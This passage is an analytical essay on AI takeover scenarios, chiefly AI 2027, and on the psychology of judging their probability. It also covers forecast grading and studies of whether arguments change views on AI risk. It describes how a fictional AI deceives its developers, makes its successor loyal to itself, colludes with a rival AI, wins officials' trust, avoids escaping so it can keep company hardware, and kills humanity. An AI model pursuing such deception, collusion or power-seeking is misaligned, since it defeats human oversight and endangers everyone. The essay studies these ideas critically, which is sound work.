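In the "race" ending, which the authors thought more likely, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 advises officials so well that they give it more and more authority. The American and Chinese AI systems each persuade their own government that the other is arming, and both countries set up special zones where AI manages the building of robot factories. The two systems eventually agree to serve each other's interests under cover of a peace deal, and in 2030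 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. The company cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, questions the copies separately and catches them telling contradictory lies. It replaces Agent-4 with a less capable system that has to reason in English, so people can read its plans. The president forces rival American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50% and helps make up for the delay. Researchers align the next system, and people stay in control.

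In the scenario, two committee members could change the future by changing their votes. Lifland and his co-authors don't claim that real history would depend on so little. One of Lifland's reasons for writing a second ending was that readers might otherwise think the authors more certain of disaster than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which a few months' delay wasn't enough to solve alignment, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. Their failure is a reason to worry about how governments would behave in a race, but it is weak evidence, because there may be a plausible ending that three or four writers didn't think of.

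### How the AI wins

Unlike Sable and Gwern's Clippy, Agent-4 doesn't escape. Lifland argued that escaping would be a mistake. An escaped system would have to find computing power elsewhere, when the leading companies own most of it, and the more computers it took over, the more likely people would be to notice and unite against it. A system that stays can use the company's hardware, help design the next system and advise the people who might otherwise shut it down.

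This route avoids some of the claims that sceptics find hardest to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect AI to be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI 2027* deliberately leaves superhuman persuasion out of its plot. It says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, since many officials already want to believe that it is safe and its advice really is the best available. A sceptic would have to argue that officials would resist a very useful adviser, which is harder to defend than the claim that AI won't be superhumanly persuasive.

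The story also deals with AI's dependence on human labour. Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, more than two years before the AI kills people. The AI waits to make sure it can survive without them, since it has little to lose by waiting. Although the story's takeover ends in extinction, Lifland thinks it less than 50% likely that misaligned AI would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take few resources. So readers who believe that some humans would survive anything are disagreeing with the extinction, not the takeover.

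Filan raised a better objection, asking why Agent-4 manages to give Agent-5 the right goals when human researchers find it so hard to do this with an AI. Lifland's main answer was that Agent-4 can put in far more effort. By late 2027 in the story, 300,000 copies of it are working at 60 times human speed, which is equivalent to 18 million researchers. He also suggested that it may be easier for a system to pass on goals it already has than for people to replace them with different ones. The first answer is reasonable if alignment can be solved with more work. If it can't, Agent-4 would be taking a serious risk by building a successor.

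The plot also depends on one company being clearly ahead. Lifland said that OpenAI seemed to have a lead when the authors started writing in early 2024, and that by the time they realised the race might be closer, changing that assumption would have affected the rest of the story. If several companies were evenly matched, each would have its own AI systems to look for signs of disloyalty, although he thinks one company might still win the government's trust and pull ahead. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario by Steven Veld in which superhuman AI systems compete for control.

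### Reception

*AI 2027* received attention near the top of the range Lifland had expected. A column in *The Star*, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), described it as carefully researched science fiction. Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about it for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (May 2025).

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists dozens of people who read drafts, including Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist well known for his scepticism about current AI methods. Reviewing a draft does not imply agreement. According to a reader of the project's blog, Marcus has called the result a narrative masquerading as a forecast, and the economist Tyler Cowen thinks the authors should have submitted it to a journal.

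The title of AI 2027 made the danger vivid, but it gave many readers the false impression that the authors were confident about that year. They thought 2027 was the most likely year when they published it, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and, as he recalls, Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. The most likely year can come well before the median because AI could arrive decades later than expected but not decades earlier. They added a note to the website in November 2025 to explain this.

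The models behind the dates also had problems. One extended the trend in the length of coding tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person. In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that the curve it used had little support. The curve also rose so steeply that it predicted superhuman coding within a few years almost regardless of what AI could do at the start. Lifland told Filan that titotal and an earlier critic, Peter Johnson, had found real problems, and that his team changed the model. But Lifland accepted only some of titotal's technical objections and rejected almost all of titotal's arguments that such forecasts have little value.

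The authors had mostly chosen the dates before building that model, so its flaws make their published reasoning look weaker but don't show that the dates are wrong. To find out whether they are, people have to compare the story with events.

### Marking the forecast

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their own scenario with what had happened. Taking all the quantitative measures together, they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The table gives some of the results.

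| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% is an average over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want to count so heavily. One graph also contained an error. Progress in the length of coding tasks was 1.04 times as fast as a central prediction from the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph.

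Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but admitted that some were easy because they had already come true when the story was published. This is a respectable record for such a detailed forecast. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid improvement that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. One of the graders later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the story's forecast.

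### Why the dates don't settle the takeover

The predictions marked so far are about what AI systems can do, how much money they make and how much computing power they use, not about AI taking control. Suppose a concerned person and a sceptic each thought there was a 70% chance that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025. When it does, neither has a reason to change their view about whether Agent-4 would betray its developer, because both thought the result equally likely.

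Disagreements about AI are often of this kind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people may expect human-level AI later because they think test scores are a poor guide to it, rather than because they expect slower progress on the tests. It gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example. If accurate forecasts of test scores can't settle when human-level AI will arrive, they are even less likely to settle what it will do.

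Researchers can catch a model lying or sabotaging its work before it does any damage, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* therefore went too far in saying that nobody can judge the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. But good behaviour by a weak system is consistent with both of the story's endings, and so is a missed date. If no superhuman coder exists by the end of 2027, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about the timing, but Agent-4's strategy might work just as well in 2035.

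The plausibility of the takeover depends more on the speed of progress than on the date. OpenBrain goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months, so the committee has only a few weeks to consider evidence that would normally take years to sort out. Lifland himself expects this stage to take about two years, and he sees a one-in-five chance that it will take about ten years or more. Progress that slow would make the takeover less plausible because people would have much more time to test a system like Agent-4 and build a safer one.

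### Predicting the winner without the moves

Some people think that writing a takeover story concedes too much. When sceptics ask for a mechanism, Yudkowsky replies that a person about to play a much stronger chess program can predict who will win, but not the program's moves. Anyone who could reliably predict those moves would be as good at chess as the program. By this reasoning, a human author's plan for taking over the world is likely to be worse than a superintelligence's, so showing that the human plan would fail doesn't show that people are safe.

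Critics answer that this makes the claim untestable, because any objection can be met by saying that a superintelligence would think of something else. They have a point, since people trust a chess program to win because it has played a huge number of games under fixed rules, and there is no comparable record of superintelligences in conflict with civilisations. The chess comparison shows that people can know the result without knowing the moves, but not that we are in that position with AI.

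Researchers can partly test Yudkowsky's claim, though, by studying whether more capable AI systems keep beating less capable opponents in hacking, negotiation and other contests with messier rules than chess. If extra ability soon stopped helping, that would count against the claim.

Chess players start with equal forces, and even a strong player who gives away enough pieces will lose. An AI system would start with no legal rights and no property, on computers that other people can switch off. To decide whether its ability could make up for these disadvantages, we have to look at its situation and consider some actions it could take. The chess comparison is therefore most persuasive to people who already think ability matters far more than resources, which is one of the things sceptics doubt.

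The AI Futures Project uses the same comparison but reaches a different practical conclusion. When AI overtakes the best humans in *AI 2027*, the group says it is now guessing the moves of a much better player. It continues anyway because it thinks much of the value of the exercise would be lost if it simply announced that the AI would find a way to win.

One way to reconcile the two views is to treat a human-written plan as a minimum for what an AI could do. If the plan would work, a system that can think of everything its authors thought of could do at least as well. But this holds only if the plan would succeed against sensible opponents. We learn very little about a more capable system from a scenario in which the defenders are careless.

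### Finding the step people reject

*AI 2027* invited readers to write their own version, starting from where they think the story first goes wrong. It offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative, naming Clymer's story as one that would meet the standard, and smaller payments to anyone who found an error or changed the authors' minds about an important forecast. Lifland told Filan he was disappointed by how little good work this produced.

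Some critics did say where they disagreed. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the scenario "way off" and predicts that AI will not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. The scenario needs that step to reach superintelligence, and without superintelligence the committee has nothing to vote on.

A hardware engineer who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog objected to a later step. He argued that people who work with software underestimate how slowly physical things change. Engineers improve robots one prototype at a time, and nobody can double the output of the world's leading chip manufacturer in a year. If he is right, the race ending is far too fast in having factories produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028.

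But the AI has already won by then. Slower factories would delay the moment when it could do without people and might give people more chances to notice what had happened, but wouldn't by themselves return control to anyone. A detailed story makes it possible to ask the engineer whether he accepts everything about the takeover except the robots, or thinks that an AI without robots would never be secure.

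*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five main scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios vary according to whether AI improves quickly or gradually and whether one developer or many control it. A reader who doubts rapid progress can turn to a gradual scenario instead of dismissing the exercise. The drawback is that there is no single forecast to check against what happens.

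### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project thinks that anyone who proposes a plan for making advanced AI go well should write a detailed scenario of what would happen if people tried it. It calls this "scenario scrutiny." One test is whether the scenario is in equilibrium, meaning that the main countries and companies act in line with their incentives. It counts against a plan if it works only when a government acts against its own interests.

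Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that governments often don't follow their interests. One pointed to Donald Trump's tariffs and suggested that a public insult from China's leader could change American AI policy overnight. The reply was that the test is a sanity check, not an absolute requirement, and that a plan can depend on a president behaving irrationally if its author explains why he probably will. Another reader wanted scenarios to be clearer about authority, since many rely on an unstated assumption that somebody has the power to order a pause, check that everyone has stopped and punish cheats.

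These tests are also useful for takeover stories. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people make most of their mistakes because they fear falling behind a rival. China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development, and the American president refuses because his side is winning. Someone who thinks a real president would take the deal has a specific reason to doubt the story, and can argue about it without having an opinion on superintelligence.

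In July 2026 the AI Futures Project put its own preferred policy through this process in *AI 2040*, which describes a world where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* recommends an agreement between the major powers, with a slowdown that each side can verify. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. It is therefore fair to ask whether governments could do this and whether it would work, but it would be a mistake to mark the scenario down because they do something else.

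### Letting other people choose

In a tabletop exercise, several players make the decisions that a single author would make in a written scenario. The AI Futures Project's version takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. The story starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. By its own count, the organisation has run the exercise more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

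Most games end with superintelligence, which does what people intend in some games and is misaligned in others. Every game has cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war. In some games, governments are so inattentive that the leading company ends up with the power.

The exercises are a good way to test whether the people in a story behave believably. A reader can dismiss the 6–4 vote as something the plot needed, but it is harder to dismiss a decision that a congressional staffer made under pressure, without knowing how the game would end. The exercises also produce moves that one author might never have considered. Lifland and his co-authors say that running them forced them to be far more concrete than people usually are about these questions.

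The exercises are much less useful for testing whether AI could take over. The game begins after AI has become superhuman at coding, so players who doubt this will happen soon have to set that doubt aside. Somebody also has to decide how capable the AI is at each stage and whether it is loyal, and those decisions largely determine who wins. The AI Futures Project reports that misalignment happens "sometimes" without saying how often. Even an exact count would mostly reflect what the organisers and players already believed about AI, so it wouldn't be an estimate of the risk.

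## How added detail changes judgements of probability

Suppose one person predicts that AI will take control of the world by 2040. Another predicts that an American company's AI will do it in 2031, by making itself indispensable to officials and then releasing an engineered disease. The detailed prediction can come true only if the general one does, so it can't be more probable. Yet many people would find it easier to believe, because it describes how the takeover would happen.

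The principle involved is the conjunction rule. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

whether or not A and B have anything to do with each other. A scenario is a conjunction of everything in it, so each event the author adds lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, or at best leaves it unchanged. The chance of the ending is a different quantity. AI could take over in countless ways that no author has written down, so someone can consistently give *AI 2027* a one-in-a-million chance of coming true exactly as written and still think takeover likely.

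### Causes and motives

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people in their experiments ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller".

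Their forecasting experiments are closer to takeover stories. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. The table shows this result and two similar ones, using geometric means for the averages.

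| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The flood estimates came from 245 students. The shorter question covered a flood anywhere in North America, so it included every Californian flood covered by the longer one.

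Tversky and Kahneman think that when people judge how likely a cause and its effect are to both occur, they find it more natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. That probability is often high, and it raises their estimate of both occurring. In another experiment, 58% of students said that a man was more likely to be over 55 and to have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's age and an unrelated man's heart attack, the share making the error fell to 29%.

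Adding a cause to a scenario raises its judged probability most when the cause is plausible but readers wouldn't have thought of it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what the police might conclude about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. Only 23% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. When the words "to prevent him from talking to the police" were added, 50% did, although the longer version excludes every other motive for the killing. Takeover stories contain many such causes. A reader who can't see why an AI would cooperate with a rival country's AI may find the alliance believable once the author supplies a reason.

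Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group of forecasters saw only one version of the question, so nobody had reason to misread the shorter one as meaning a suspension without an invasion.

But because the experiment used separate groups, it can't show which estimate was wrong. Perhaps 0.14% was too low because the forecasters who read only about the suspension didn't think of Poland, and the extra detail reminded the others of something they should have considered anyway. Similarly, a sceptic who gives takeover a 0.1% chance might read a good story and realise that they had overlooked a route to it. They could then reasonably raise their estimate of takeover in general, but it would be a mistake to give the story 0.5% and leave the general claim at 0.1%.

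Later evidence suggests that the fallacy depends on the material. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated two character studies online with 1,032 people. One group estimated that about 10 out of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and another estimated that about 19 were bank tellers and feminists. The effect did not appear for James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family who learned crafts in Asia. The estimates were about 18 in 100 for "Republicans" and 15 for "Republicans and artists", which is consistent with the rule. Chandrashekar and colleagues call this a likely failed replication. They also found no sign that the word "and" confused people.

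These replications used character sketches, so they provide little evidence about chains of causes. The forecasting experiments added only one event to a sentence, far less detail than a scenario of many pages contains. Even the Polish invasion raised the average estimate by a factor of only about 3.4, while the median forecasts of the concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 study differed by a factor of about 170.

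### Dividing a category into cases

A general claim can also seem less likely than it is, because people don't think of all the ways it could come true. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Unpacking" a description, by listing the cases it covers, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. People give a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to a death from "natural causes", though both phrases cover the same deaths.

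People might reasonably take such a list as a hint that the cases on it are common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked participants to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Participants had no reason to take their own digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

*Medicine in words and numbers* reports the same pattern in medical diagnosis. Participants read three case descriptions and judged the probability of two named diagnoses and of "other". The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total was higher in all three cases, and it exceeded 100% by more when the questionnaire divided "other" into specific diseases.

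How a question divides up the possibilities can also affect the judgements of people who know very little, because they tend to start by giving each possibility equal probability. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a repeat of experiments first published in 2003, reproduced most of the original results, but the effects were generally weaker and two of the tests failed.

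Added detail can give a single takeover story more conditions, all of which have to hold, or it can introduce alternative routes to takeover, any one of which would be enough. Someone asked about "AI takeover" may picture only an army of robots. Their estimate will probably rise if the question mentions takeover through sabotaged research, trusted advice to governments, control of factories, cyberattacks "or any other means". The new estimate may be more accurate, if they had overlooked some of those routes, or it may be too high.

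Sceptics can use the same technique by unpacking "people stay in control" into monitoring, treaties, shutdowns, loyal AI systems and slow progress, which should make takeover seem less likely. A survey that divides only one outcome into cases will tilt the answers towards that outcome, so a fair survey would divide both.

Tversky and Kahneman describe a related bias in how people judge plans. People tend to overrate the chance of an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. An AI's secret plan to seize power needs a series of steps, so readers may overestimate its chance of success. But they may also overestimate a developer's plan to keep the AI under control, which needs a series of steps too and could fail in many ways that each look unlikely.

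### When an outcome is hard to picture

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Students who had imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than students who had imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the championship the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

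Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the outcome they imagined, and this made no further difference. He attributes the effect to the "availability heuristic", a habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. If he is right, a takeover story could make takeover seem more likely to a reader by being vivid, even if its explanation of how the AI wins adds nothing.

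If ease of imagining makes an event seem more likely, difficulty should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, tested this by asking students to imagine catching a disease. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches, and others about ones that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the disease made it seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture and less likely when they were hard. The students treated their difficulty in imagining the disease as evidence that it was unlikely, even though the difficulty had no bearing on how rare it was.

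People draw a similar conclusion when they struggle to think of examples. Those asked to recall many things they do that put their health at risk can rate their risk lower than those asked to recall only a few. The longer list is harder to produce, and they take the difficulty as a sign that they are fairly safe.

An unconvincing takeover story may therefore leave readers less worried than no story at all. Suppose someone with no firm view reads an account in which the AI wins by inventing microscopic factories, and cannot picture how these would work. They may conclude that takeover is far-fetched, even though they have only found one version of it unconvincing. Asking a sceptic to think of ten ways AI could take over might also leave them less worried, because most people would run out after two or three.

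Difficulty imagining a takeover can be evidence against one, though one reader's trouble with a single story is hardly any evidence. If a hundred well-informed people spent years looking for a way AI could take control and found none, that would be some evidence against takeover. It would be weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might find routes that people can't.

None of this research involved AI, and the experiments on imagining were fairly small. In some studies, imagining a childhood event seemed to make people surer that it had happened. Critics have argued that this change was a statistical artefact, because people who give unusually low ratings the first time tend to give higher ones the second time anyway. That criticism doesn't apply to Carroll's election result, since he compared people who had imagined different winners, not the same people before and after.

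### Ten steps and five routes

Consider a takeover story with ten steps, each with a 0.8 chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. A reader who looks at the steps one by one will find every one of them likely, but the chance of the whole story is

0.8^10 ≈ 11%

Now suppose there are five such stories, any one of which would end in takeover, and that they are independent of each other. Each has an 89% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

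1 − (1 − 0.8^10)^5 ≈ 43%

Someone can use the first calculation to argue that takeover is unlikely, and someone else can use the second to argue that it is nearly as likely as not. They may agree about every step and disagree only about how many routes lead to takeover.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because takeover stories share many of their steps. Most of them need AI to become extremely capable, to have goals its makers didn't intend and to hide those goals well enough to avoid correction. If one of these things doesn't happen, several stories fail together. Suppose that five of the ten steps are common to all five routes and the other five are independent. The chance of takeover by at least one route becomes

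0.8^5 × (1 − (1 − 0.8^5)^5) ≈ 28%

If the five stories shared all ten steps, they would be one story, and the probability would be 11% again. A collection of takeover stories may therefore look like much better evidence than it is. Five stories with different weapons but the same assumptions about AI's goals add very little for a reader who doubts those assumptions.

### Carlsmith's six premises

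Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5% is the best-known attempt to work out the risk in stages. These are the credences he multiplied, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that plan | 0.65 |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 0.80 |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 0.40 |
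| Some misaligned agents seek power in high-impact ways | 0.65 |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power | 0.40 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

Carlsmith treats the result as rough, and it is very sensitive to small changes in the credences. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would give 12%, while lowering each by ten points would give 1.8%. Several small changes in the same direction would therefore have been enough to reach his later figure of more than 10%.

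Soares objected that dividing a claim into many stages biases the final estimate downwards. One reason is that people are reluctant to write down numbers close to 1, and a little caution at each stage compounds. Someone who has 97% confidence in each of six premises should reach 83%, but if they write 90% each time out of caution, they get 53%.

They may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the fifth premise, Carlsmith is describing a world in which people have deployed misaligned AI systems that are already seeking power and doing serious harm. Precautions have failed repeatedly in that world, and its other defences may be poor. A reader who thinks about today's governments and companies instead will probably give too low a probability. Finally, the list may leave out other routes to the same outcome. If misaligned systems were easy to avoid but somebody built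 one deliberately, Carlsmith's third premise would be false and AI might still take over.

These are good reasons to check the credences and add any missing routes, but not to stop multiplying. If takeover does depend on six things, it is no more likely when we avoid listing them, and a single intuitive estimate may hide that one of the six is very doubtful. Carlsmith also stated his premises conditionally, which answers part of the objection if readers take the conditions seriously.

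The choice that Teshi noticed in the 2023 study, between listing the steps to catastrophe and the steps to survival, can greatly change an estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe requires six things to happen, and gives each an 80% chance, will put the risk at 26%. If they instead think survival requires six things to go right, and give each an 80% chance, they will put it at 74%. Anyone whose estimate changes this much should be less confident in it, because it depends mostly on how they set out the problem.

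### Details as a burden

Yudkowsky has co-written a takeover story, but he has also warned for years about how stories affect people's judgement. He advises readers to treat each detail as a separate claim that the author has to justify. If a story has an AI escape in March by exploiting a fault in a company's payroll software, the author needs a reason to expect an escape and further reasons to expect March and the payroll software. It isn't enough that the details fit together. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point about lawyers, who can make a case more convincing by guessing at a motive, even though each guess makes their account of the crime less likely to be true.

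Yudkowsky also objects to generalising from fiction, as when people cite *The Terminator* in arguments about AI as if it had happened. Screenwriters choose events that make a good film, so films are not a fair sample of possible futures. Serious scenarios have a milder version of this problem. Their writers want to inform people but still need a plot, and it is hard to make one from an AI that does useful work for forty years without incident.

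The defence of scenarios is that a vague belief is very hard to test. Someone can believe for years that AI could take over without noticing that the takeover they imagine requires the AI to hide from its developer while running on the developer's computers. Writing the story down forces them to explain how the AI would do that. If they can't, they have found a place where their belief may be wrong. Sceptics can learn just as much by writing down how people would detect a dangerous system, who would order its shutdown and why everyone would obey.

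Yudkowsky's warnings are compatible with this defence because they apply to a different use of the same story. Details are useful for finding mistakes, but inventing them doesn't make a conclusion more probable. Some readers, however, will mistake a story's details for the claim itself, and may then think they have ruled out the danger by showing that the payroll software is secure.

### Which steps the ending depends on

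A sensible way to read a takeover scenario is to ask, at each step, whether something else could have the same effect and, if not, how the scenario would end without that step. The AI might fail to gain control, or it might gain control later or less violently. In *AI 2027*, for example, people would survive under AI control if the biological weapon failed, but there would be no takeover if the AI had no wish to keep power.

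Suppose that four steps of the ten-step story are indispensable and that each of the other six has one independent substitute, which also has a 0.8 chance of working. A replaceable step then fails only if both versions fail, so it has a 0.96 chance of success. The chance of reaching the ending is

0.8^4 × 0.96^6 ≈ 32%

while the story as written still has a chance of only 11%. A critic who shows that one replaceable step is impossible has ruled out the story, but the chance of the ending falls only to about 27%, because the substitute may still work.

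An objection to an indispensable step matters far more. If one of the four steps is that the AI would want control, and a reader gives that a 5% chance instead of 80%, the chance of the ending falls from 32% to 2%. Better substitutes for the other steps could not raise the chance above 5%. To change this reader's mind, an author would have to write less about how the AI wins and give better reasons to think it would try.

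## Experiments on whether arguments and stories change minds

Several researchers have asked people about AI risk before and after giving them something to read or hear, in most cases essays, short arguments, talks or news reports. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly gave some people a takeover story, such as *AI 2027*, a video or a film, and others an abstract argument for the same conclusion. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether telling a story helps. The existing experiments can still show how much people change their minds, and which people do.

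Most of these experiments measured beliefs, a few measured priorities, and none followed people to see what they did afterwards. The difference matters because someone may raise their estimate of the risk from 5% to 10% and still care more about the rent, or may rank AI among the world's most urgent problems and never write to a politician about it.

### Essays and short arguments

In 2016 Scott Alexander asked more than 3,000 readers of his blog to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous. The fifth, a placebo by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. The AI essays were clearly more persuasive than the placebo, but the differences between the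 four were small enough to be due to chance. One of them was about a fifth as long as the others, by its author's estimate, and was almost as persuasive.

A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, which is more than one might expect from a single essay, though roughly a third of the participants didn't return for the second survey.

Alexander also asked people to rate the likelihood of several separate steps, again from 1 to 10.

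| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Will people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Will human-level AI become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Will it become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Would a superintelligent AI turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Would a hostile superintelligence defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Even before reading, these people found it easier to believe that a hostile superintelligence would win than that human-level AI would arrive this century, so a story about how the AI wins would have addressed one of their smaller doubts. They were not typical, since only about 2% had never heard of the AI risk debate. But the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also had strong doubts about timing.

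The ratings rose by similar amounts on four of the five questions, although the essays emphasised different things. Alexander suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised their answers to everything. A commenter on the blog suggested that some readers were being polite to a writer they liked. The placebo can't rule this out, because people who read about simulations had no reason to think Alexander wanted them to worry more about AI.

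In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans for the research group AI Impacts. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the chance again. The eleven included a control, the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

In a small first round, every argument came with counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve left them unchanged. Grace and Young removed the counterarguments for the main round, which had about 500 people. In that round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect and some people changed their answers at random, a split at least as uneven as 20 to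 15 would occur about one time in fifteen.

People's opinions of an argument did not reliably predict its effect on them. They rated an argument about music the third most compelling, although it gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. One participant gave an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate of the risk from 26% to zero. Asking readers whether they found a takeover story convincing could therefore be a badly misleading way to judge its effect.

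Arguments about human activity getting out of hand, such as people gaining catastrophic tools or events moving too fast, raised estimates most. Arguments that presented AI systems as rivals to humanity came next. An appeal to expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it suggested that experts put the risk at about 5%, lower than many participants' own estimates. Only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, so the order might change if the poll were repeated. But the poll doesn't support the idea that takeover is the most persuasive part of the case.

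### Debates, talks and news reports

In June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued at the Munk Debates, a series run by a Canadian foundation, that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 61% agreed with Bengio and Tegmark by one account and 63% by another.

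Many people took this as a defeat for the concerned side, but the vote is very weak evidence. The voting system failed on the night, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and it isn't clear how many people replied. Even a perfect count would be hard to interpret. When both sides persuade the same share of their opponents, the larger side loses more people than it gains. If 12% of each side had switched, agreement would have fallen to

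0.67 × 0.88 + 0.33 × 0.12 ≈ 63%

with neither side arguing any better than the other.

Nate Soares had a friendlier audience at Harvard in March 2026, at an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent about 35 in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before a short question-and-answer session. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered a survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. This definition covers most takeovers, so the survey is more relevant here than one about extinction alone.

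The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of 89) did not change their answer. The size of the change depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
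| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The figures for the experts come from two people who changed their answers, so they don't show that experts became less worried. The study also had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. People who have just heard a speaker argue that everyone will die may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the published average overstates the effect on the whole audience.

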